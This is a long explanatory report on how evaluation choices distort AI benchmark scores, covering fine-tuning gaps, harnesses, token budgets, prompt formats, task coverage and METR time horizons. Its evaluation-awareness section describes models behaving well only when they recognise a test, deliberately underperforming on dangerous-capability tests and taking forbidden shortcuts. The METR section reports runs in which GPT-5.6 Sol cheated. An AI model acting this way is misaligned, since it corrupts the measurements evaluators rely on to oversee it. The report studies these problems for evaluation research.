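A is the model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Below a compute threshold c, models only guess, with accuracy r. Above it, accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute at a rate α. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of new models over old ones with the same compute. This lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

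They then fine-tuned (further trained) every model on the same material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The new models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from zero. The old models gained far more from the extra training, as we would expect if the new models had already had similar training.

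Accuracy still rose steadily with compute after fine-tuning, and the equation explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. Fine-tuning therefore didn't produce this result by pushing every model up to the same ceiling.

A weakness remains because nobody assigned the new models their original training. They differ from the old ones in other ways, and fine-tuning might even out some of those differences too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to create the gap using only the old models, keeping one copy of each unchanged and fine-tuning another. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the real new models had. When both sets of copies received further task training, the lead shrank to 0.6 points. This is strong evidence that task training can open a gap of that size. The claim that it did so in the real new models is still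 an inference, but the gaps are similar in size and the same treatment removes both.

They also changed the format of the questions. In the standard version of ARC, a set of school-level questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI games discussed below, the prompt doesn't list the possible answers. Instead, the evaluator appends each one to the question in turn and counts the one the model gives the highest probability as its answer. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, works the same way. The experimenters rewrote both tests in the style of MMLU, which lists four options, and rewrote MMLU without the list.

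| Benchmark | Gap between new and old models, options not listed | Gap, options listed | Gap, options listed, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

The questions call for the same knowledge in both formats, so the new models' advantage was mostly in answering multiple-choice questions, and they didn't necessarily know more. Contamination is also unlikely to explain the lead. A model that had memorised MMLU's answers should have kept some of its lead without the answer options, and also after other models had trained on different questions.

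Unequal preparation also distorted other conclusions. Qwen 1.5, a model family whose pretraining explicitly included instruction data, looked clearly better than two older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, until all three had the same fine-tuning. Some abilities had also seemed to emerge suddenly once models reached a certain size. On MMLU, older models began to score above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute, but after practice on 64,000 examples they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less.

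The new models may still have been an improvement for the people using them. The adjusted comparison holds pretraining compute fixed, but developers had begun to train smaller models on more data, and smaller models are much cheaper to run. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion at similar pretraining compute.

### Training before testing as a general remedy

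The same research group later turned the adjustment into a method for comparing models. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training set before testing it on that benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

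They then measured how well the benchmarks agreed about which models were better, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Without fine-tuning, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means (ignoring ties) that they put about 76% of all pairs of models in the same order. With fine-tuning, the average was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately without fine-tuning, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84 with it.

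After fine-tuning, rankings on one benchmark better predicted rankings on another, and a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. This improves one kind of external validity, but benchmarks can agree with each other and still be poor measures of what users care about. Zhang and colleagues think the method removes differences in preparation. It might also remove real differences that a user would notice.

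Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for their reading. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which no model could have seen in training. For base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (τ of 0.78), so the models were probably already in roughly that order before fine-tuning. For models that developers had trained to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. That is a sensible way to find benchmarks on which the method works, but it means the average slightly overstates how well the method would work on other benchmarks.

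This method is often impractical for outside evaluators because it requires fine-tuning the model, which some commercial providers don't readily allow. Many benchmarks also no longer come with a training set. Zhang and colleagues argue that providers should make fine-tuning easier, and that needing fewer benchmarks partly offsets the extra cost of each one. For now, an outside evaluator who can't fine-tune a closed model has only its raw score.

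The raw score may also be the right one. A clinic that will use a chatbot as shipped has no reason to discount its performance because the developer prepared it well. If the clinic plans to train the model on its own records first, the fine-tuned ranking is more useful. Zhang and colleagues accept this and present their method as a complement to direct testing. The same choice arises in safety evaluations, where the raw score describes what an ordinary user gets and a fine-tuned score comes closer to what someone could do by training a copy of the model further.

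### One model in two harnesses

On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation that runs the benchmark, attributes the difference mainly to the harness.

Its Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing long sessions. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and when the conversation grows too long, it compresses the older part, a step called compaction.

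The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model produces before it acts. The 62.7% came from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize published results for all six settings, so we can compare like with like:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
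| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The effect of the harness ranges from 36 to 81 points, depending on the effort setting. Effort changes scores a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, perhaps because scores there are already close to 100%. An experiment that varied the harness at only one effort setting would have missed this. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so it is hard to say whether "none" really beats "low" in the Standard harness. Chance is unlikely to explain the harness effect, which is large and in the same direction at every setting.

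Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticized the Standard harness, based on a test of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark's public games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this result. Neither comparison tested the two settings separately, so we don't know how much each contributed.

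The two organisations want to estimate different things. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage with the minimal interface, and it wants to compare developers' models without custom harnesses. OpenAI replies that its products retain reasoning and use compaction, so a score without them measures a configuration that its customers don't normally get. Both positions are reasonable, but if every developer supplied its own harness, a ranking would no longer compare the models alone. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels.

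Readers can easily overlook which harness produced a score. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra therefore scored 55 points higher than Sol in the same harness, which is still a very large improvement. The other 37 points of the apparent gain came from using Astra's best score, which it achieved in a different harness.

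A harness can also contain knowledge of particular tasks, in which case it may help only on those tasks. The Decoder, another technology news site, reported that with a hand-built harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Retained reasoning and compaction are general-purpose settings, so their benefit is more likely to carry over to other long tasks, although a test on puzzle games can't establish that.

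### How the score changes with the token budget

A token budget is easier to vary than a harness because it is a number. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with budgets far above the usual ones. Every model used the same harness and made five attempts at each task in each of two conditions, with up to 999 answers allowed per attempt. In one condition the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other only that the answer had been saved. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

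| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
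| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

(Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is from its upper end.)

The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the starting budget. On HealthBench, by contrast, 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is the least precise because the experiment used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied widely between models.

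Cyberattack tests are the most obviously relevant to safety, and performance on them kept rising with budget. McFadyen and colleagues included earlier AISI data on ten models and 71 exercises in which an agent proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text. They counted a model as still improving if, over the last doubling of the budget, its success rate rose at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model had levelled off at a low score, and the newest had levelled off near the top.

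AISI also reports that agents solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. It also calculated time horizons for the models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

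Budget limits affect time horizons so strongly because they cut off attempts at long tasks while leaving short ones unaffected. In AISI's data, the number of tokens needed to solve a task grows roughly as the time a person needs raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The simulated attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

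The token limit also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Newer models generally make better use of a large budget, so a low limit hides more of their ability than of older models' ability. Over a year of releases, AISI's fitted trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Tracking progress at the lower limit would have accurately measured performance at that limit but underestimated how quickly well-funded attackers were gaining capability.

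Other experiments show that extra tokens have diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but at the largest budgets each tenfold increase helped less than spending the same tokens on many independent attempts would have. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), AI agents tried to train other models to score higher on benchmarks. Extra tokens helped on easier tasks, but on harder ones the agents refined their original strategy when they needed a different one, and the gains stopped. This experiment isolated the effect of the budget less well, because the agents that used more tokens also worked differently.

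Feedback may explain much of the variation. McFadyen and colleagues found that further submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points if the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 if it wasn't. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, feedback had no clear effect on the final success rate. Whether a test should provide feedback depends on the situation it represents. An intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but a doctor asking a model for a diagnosis can't mark each suggestion right or wrong until the correct one appears.

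The scoring rule also affects measured success rates. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with its best submission, even in the condition without feedback. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and on HealthBench models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Best-submission rates are suitable for estimating what an attacker could eventually achieve, but they are too high to represent the results for a user who will read one answer and act on it.

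### What lies behind a swing of 70%

Evaluators also make many smaller choices, such as how to format a question and where to cut off the answer. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, claims that evaluation choices alone can change accuracy by up to 70%. Its plain-language summary describes the same model scoring anywhere from near zero to about 90%.

The summary gives three examples of the choices responsible: the format of the questions, whether the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, and how long the answer may be. If an evaluator asks for step-by-step reasoning and then cuts the model off after a few dozen tokens, the model may never reach an answer, and we should expect a score near zero. Such a result shows that a bad setup can make a capable model look incapable, but it is weak evidence that competent evaluators would disagree by 70 points.

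The figure is also the largest swing among many combinations of model and settings, so it will be far above the typical one. BenchCouncil's *LLM Evaluatology*, a leaderboard based on the same framework, repeats the figure and attributes it to "small, undocumented choices", but gives no breakdown by factor. For a particular benchmark, an evaluator would need to know the typical effect of each choice across the settings people use. The framework's method is suited to producing such estimates because it varies several choices together and separates their individual effects from their interactions.

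Part of the apparent sensitivity to prompts may come from the grader. A grader that accepts only a single letter will fail a model that writes out the right answer in words, and a new prompt can change how often this happens without changing what the model knows. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether answers were correct, and found that scores then varied much less between prompts and model rankings became more consistent. They conclude that models are more robust to changes in the prompt than researchers had believed. Scores still depend on the prompt, but a better grader would remove some of that dependence.

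Prompts can still make a comparison unfair. Li, Wu and colleagues note in *Instance-level Randomization* that changing the worked examples in a prompt can shift scores and even reverse rankings, and that different models do best with different settings. Any fixed setting may therefore favour one model over another. They propose choosing such settings at random for each question, so that no single choice can bias the whole test.

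### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for safety evaluations, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass and may behave differently afterwards. A model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities could also deliberately underperform, making its score too low.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures recognition by showing models a transcript and asking whether it came from a benchmark or from real use. One transcript contains a spreadsheet task about profit and loss and a warning that the user will also grade the final message. Models in Anthropic's Opus and Google's Gemini 3.1 series treated the warning as decisive. One explanation was that a real client wouldn't announce that the responses would be scored. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 based its judgement on the structure of the task instead.

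Such differences are a reason to be careful with any single rate of evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, the analysis splits the variation in the judged probability that a transcript is a test into several parts:

P(test) = average + effect of the generator + effect of the judge + interaction + remainder

The generator is the source of the transcript, and the judge is the model that classifies it. The interaction term accounts for a judge that is unusually good at classifying transcripts from one generator, or unusually likely to flag them. If the judge's effect is large, changing the judge will change the reported rate even though the test is the same.

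The rate at which a model recognizes tests also means little without its rate of false alarms. A model that labels 90% of tests as tests is good at telling them from real conversations if it mislabels only 5% of the latter, but barely can if it mislabels 85%. Even a model that answers correctly when asked whether it is being tested may not consider the possibility while working on a task.

To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, an experimenter has to change the cues and keep the task the same. In the spreadsheet task, it would be better to replace the sentence about grading than to delete it, because the sentence also implies that the final message matters. Without it, the model might write a less careful message for reasons unrelated to any test. The replacement should make the same demand in an ordinary way, such as by mentioning that a manager will read the message. The experimenter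 should then check that recognition has fallen. A model like GPT-5.4, which relied on the structure of the task, might still recognise the test without the sentence, and unchanged behaviour would then be no evidence about the effect of awareness.

A safety score could be misleading even if evaluators count every violation correctly, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of the runs it recognises as tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognises 75% of the test runs, evaluators will observe a rate of 4%. If it mistakes 5% of real work for a test, the rate in real use will be 9.6%, more than twice as high.

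Evaluators couldn't obtain the example's shortcut rates, 2% when the model recognises a test and 10% when it doesn't, by sorting runs according to whether the model mentioned a test. Strange, artificial tasks are easier to recognise and may also offer fewer temptations, so recognised runs could look safer even if recognition had no effect. Changing only the cues avoids this problem. If recognition then falls from 75% to 25% and the shortcut rate rises from 4% to 8%, the example's figures are about right. If the shortcut rate stays at 4%, awareness probably isn't what restrains the model. Evaluators can also build tests from real user conversations, which contain fewer artificial cues.

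### From an effect in an experiment to its size in ordinary use

An experiment of this kind measures the effect of the factor on the score, which is γ in the formula for omitted-variable bias. It can't measure δ, how much the factor differs between the things compared, because the experimenter sets the factor.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues come closest to measuring both the effect of task training and how much that training differs between real generations of models. In their experiment, fine-tuned old models led old models without the fine-tuning by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Real new models led old ones by 7.3 and 19.1. If task training caused the whole real gap, the difference in preparation between the generations was about 85% of the difference the experiment imposed, on both benchmarks. That figure is plausible, but it assumes the causal claim we want to test, and it applies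 only to models from 2024 and earlier. Developers' training records would settle the question, but outsiders rarely see them.

For the other factors, the missing frequency is harder to guess. ARC Prize has shown how changing the harness affects Astra's score on puzzle games, but not how often published comparisons put rival models in different harnesses. AISI's 14-hour horizon applies to an attacker willing to use 50 million tokens on each task, and experiments on token budgets can't show how many attackers are willing to use that many. Deleting a cue from a test also can't show how often real work contains similar cues. Evaluators have to get these frequencies from records of how people test and use the models.

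## Surveys of which tasks benchmarks include and leave out

The experiments on harnesses, token budgets and task training kept the tasks fixed, so they couldn't show whether those tasks resemble the work people care about. To find out, researchers have reviewed many benchmark papers, matched tasks to official lists of occupations, and compared benchmark results with success rates on real work.

### How tasks get into a benchmark

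*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) started from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation, which contained 18,796 task statements from 923 occupations. The study kept a task only if a language model judged that the occupation mainly involved computers and that someone could finish the task on one. It also dropped tasks that people do once a month or less and tasks with a missing label. This left 2,131 tasks from 287 occupations, or 11% of the original list. This sampling frame is sensible for a study of digital agents, but the results don't apply to the other 89% of tasks.

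Benchmark builders often apply further filters, mostly for good practical reasons:

| Filter | Why builders apply it | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| A program can grade the answer | Grading is cheap and consistent | Work that people have to judge, such as advice, designs and research plans |
| The task is short | Test runs and human comparisons cost less | Projects that last for weeks, where early mistakes cause later ones |
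| The written instructions are complete | Every system gets the same information | Working out what a client wants, or using knowledge of the firm |
| The task involves no other people | Conditions stay the same from run to run | Negotiation, teaching and management |
| The material is public | Other researchers can check it | Confidential records and private code |
| Current models often fail | The benchmark can separate good models from better ones | Routine work that models already do well |

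Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the real workplace tasks that the first four filters leave out, in which it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is any good.

These filters overlap, so lifting one may bring back few tasks. A month-long project usually involves colleagues and changing instructions too, and paying experts to grade it wouldn't make it fit into a standard test. The filters can also bias scores in opposite directions. The first four probably raise scores by removing work that AI systems do badly, and the use of public material can also raise them through contamination. The last filter lowers scores by removing work that AI systems do well, so we can't assume that benchmarks always overstate AI capabilities.

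### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of how benchmark builders choose tasks. This systematic review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out off-topic papers, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

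The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, including what the benchmark was said to measure, where its tasks came from and how it scored them. Some answers required judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the shares below are approximate.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
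|---|---|
| Reuse data from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Use convenience sampling only | 12.3% |
| Use convenience sampling along with other methods | 27.0% |
| Use random sampling, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Use only constructed tasks, such as questions about fictional conversations | 28.5% |
| Score by exact match with a stored answer, at least in part | 81.3% |
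| Report uncertainty or use statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

(In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues put reuse at 38.2%, a figure that their results give for human exams and other existing sources.)

Convenience sampling means taking whatever data is readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark made from them can't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Random sampling avoids this problem only if the set being sampled covers what the benchmark is meant to measure, since a random sample of AIME questions would still contain only convenient numbers.

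The lack of statistical tests makes small differences hard to interpret. If two models score 60% and 66% on 100 tasks each, and their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 6-point lead could easily be chance. The standard error measures only the chance variation from sampling tasks within the sampling frame, not how performance might differ on tasks outside it.

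About half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to, but only 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. To improve this, Bean and colleagues propose a checklist with eight headings:

- define the ability to be measured;
- measure only that ability;
- build a representative set of tasks;
- acknowledge the limits of reused data;
- prepare for contamination;
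- use statistics to compare models;
- analyse the models' errors;
- justify the benchmark's validity.

Under the third heading, Bean and colleagues recommend that builders sample from the whole space of possible tasks, check the quality of each item and include variations known to cause errors in language models. They don't expect every benchmark to meet every requirement, but they suggest that builders publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain each requirement they skipped.

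The reviewers apply the checklist to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems on which task training made such a difference. They conclude that it is generally a valid test of solving such problems, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are less satisfied with describing it as a test of "logical reasoning" rather than "math problems". Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the press release for the review, makes a similar point about medicine, where passing a multiple-choice exam is a small part of what a doctor does.

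The review's own sampling frame excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review and anything published after 2024. It counts each benchmark once, regardless of how many people use it. The review therefore makes current practice look worse than it is if the few benchmarks that developers quote at every launch are better made than the rest, and better than it is if those few are older and more contaminated.

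### Matching benchmark tasks to occupations

A benchmark can follow good practice and still cover a narrow range of work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured the range of work covered by 43 AI agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks in total. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of the tasks to O\*NET's job families and work activities, then compared the results with US employment figures. People checked 90 examples and agreed with GPT-5 on about 90% of them.

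Agent benchmarks are mostly about programming. The job family that includes it, "computer and mathematical", accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other families also do most of their work on computers but hardly appear:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

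Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since benchmark builders favour tasks with clear instructions and easily verified results. They found the same imbalance in skills. Benchmarks mostly test getting information and working with computers, and largely leave out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

Whether the imbalance is a flaw depends on the claim being made. A laboratory that wants to know how far agents can speed up AI research should test a lot of programming, whatever share of workers are programmers. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that better software skills could help agents with work in other fields. The imbalance matters when an average over such benchmarks is used to predict what will happen to office jobs. Reweighting could help where a job family has at least some tasks. The 1.4% for management is roughly 270 examples, but the 0.3% for legal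 work is only about 60, and those may all be of one kind.

Two suites in the survey come from professional work: GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, and the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. GDPval's 220 tasks covered 11 of 23 job families (47.8%) and 24 of 41 skills (58.5%), the broadest coverage in the survey. The Remote Labor Index covered 21.7% of families and 17.1% of skills, but Wang and colleagues had only nine of its projects to analyse. Adding tasks cannot lower coverage, so the comparison mainly reflects the difference in size.

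Coverage can also overstate how much of a job family a benchmark tests, because one task is enough for the whole family to count as covered, even if that task is a tiny part of the work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses a finer measure, the share of an occupation's work activities that the test includes. Models averaged 0.88 on 114 items related to the work of economists, but those items involved only 2 of the 10 activities that O\*NET lists as relevant. For regulatory affairs specialists, the score was 0.89 and the items covered 4 of 13 activities. These scores are good evidence only about the activities tested, which are a minority of those listed for each job.

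Benchmarks built from professional work are also selective samples. A freelance client has to describe a project well enough for a stranger to do it, so even real paid projects tend to have clearer instructions than the work firms keep for their own staff.

### Keeping only the tasks that current models fail

Builders who want a benchmark to last often discard the tasks that current models can already do. If model A answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the builders keep only the 400 it got wrong, its score falls from 60% to zero by construction.

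Suppose model B also answers 600 of the original questions correctly, including 500 of the ones that A got right. The other 100 are in the filtered set, so B scores 25% on it. The two models do equally well on the original questions, but B appears far better on the filtered set because the builders kept only the questions that A got wrong.

Filtering also distorts comparisons over time. A later model might answer 700 of the original questions correctly, 560 of them among A's 600. The other 140 would give it a score of 35% on the filtered set. Scores on that set would rise from 0% to 35%, while scores on the original questions would rise by 10 percentage points.

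Even model A would probably score higher on a second test. Models often give different answers between runs, so some of A's 400 mistakes were bad luck. If it got 80 of those questions right the second time, its score would rise to 20% without any change in the model. This is the reverse of the error a developer makes by publishing the best of ten scores.

The filter also raises the share of faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong for 20 of the original 1,000, a model that answers those 20 correctly is marked wrong, so they all stay in. Their share rises from 2% of the original questions to 5% of the remaining 400. If the builders filter against a stronger model that gets 900 right, the same 20 make up a fifth of the remaining 100. Errors in the answer key can then prevent any model from reaching a high score.

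Difficult benchmarks are still useful, since a test that every model passes doesn't reveal differences between them. But a score of 25% on a filtered set doesn't mean a model fails three-quarters of the work in that field. It is fairer to compare only models that the benchmark's builders didn't use for filtering, or to select tasks by their difficulty for people.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Its time horizon metric is probably the best-known summary of AI progress, and METR has been unusually open in documenting the weaknesses of its task suite.

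*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure. Its headline figure is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, whereas AISI's cyber horizons used an 80% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The paper used tasks from two existing suites, RE-Bench and HCAST, and added 66 shorter ones.

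As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the method starts with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task, or about eight times in the measurements that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

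P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the 50% time horizon, meaning the value of t at which the predicted success rate is one half, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the curve predicts 89% success on one-hour tasks and 25% on 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is then 2 hours, a quarter of the 50% horizon.

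The curve averages over tasks that can differ greatly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for the AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, it rose almost as METR assumed. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In Lee's list of METR's results,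 the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so most of that rise was in the range where progress was easiest.

### How long the tasks take people

METR times contractors who have about five years of relevant experience on average but have never seen the project before. Someone who works on the code every day would usually be faster. METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer.

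Another error has the opposite effect, making tasks look shorter than they are. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so if one person solves a task in three hours and two others give up after five, the task counts as three hours long. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were off by as much as two people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

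The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because multiplying every task's length by the same number shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

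Long tasks make all these problems worse because human completion times for them are expensive to collect. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and relies on experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

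### When models pass most of the long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails to find where the model's success rate drops to one half. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors 8 hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Only 5 of the enlarged suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

The effect was already visible in METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is so high because there were few tasks long enough to show where the model begins to fail. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

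With so few long tasks, scoring decisions can determine the result. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider these figures robust. The estimate is lower when cheating counts as failure than when it counts as success, and reclassifying a few runs on the longest tasks can greatly change where the success curve crosses 50%.

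Adding longer tasks would help, but the result would depend on which ones METR chose. If it chose tasks because current models fail them, those models' horizons would fall, for the same reason that model A's score fell to zero. When METR (2026) released the enlarged suite, it noted that the update had highlighted how important it is to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. No official list of all software work exists to sample from at random, so a horizon always refers to a particular suite.

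The chart also leaves out some models. METR prioritizes measurements that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and says its results aren't a complete record of the most capable models. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and mostly have results that a program can check. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons in other fields, including self-driving and the use of computer programs, with data that was often less reliable. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed widely. METR expects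 horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that the chart is misleading even for AI research, the field it should suit best. He compares it with figures from inside two companies. By his account, agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Forecasts of METR's 80% horizon for current models are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

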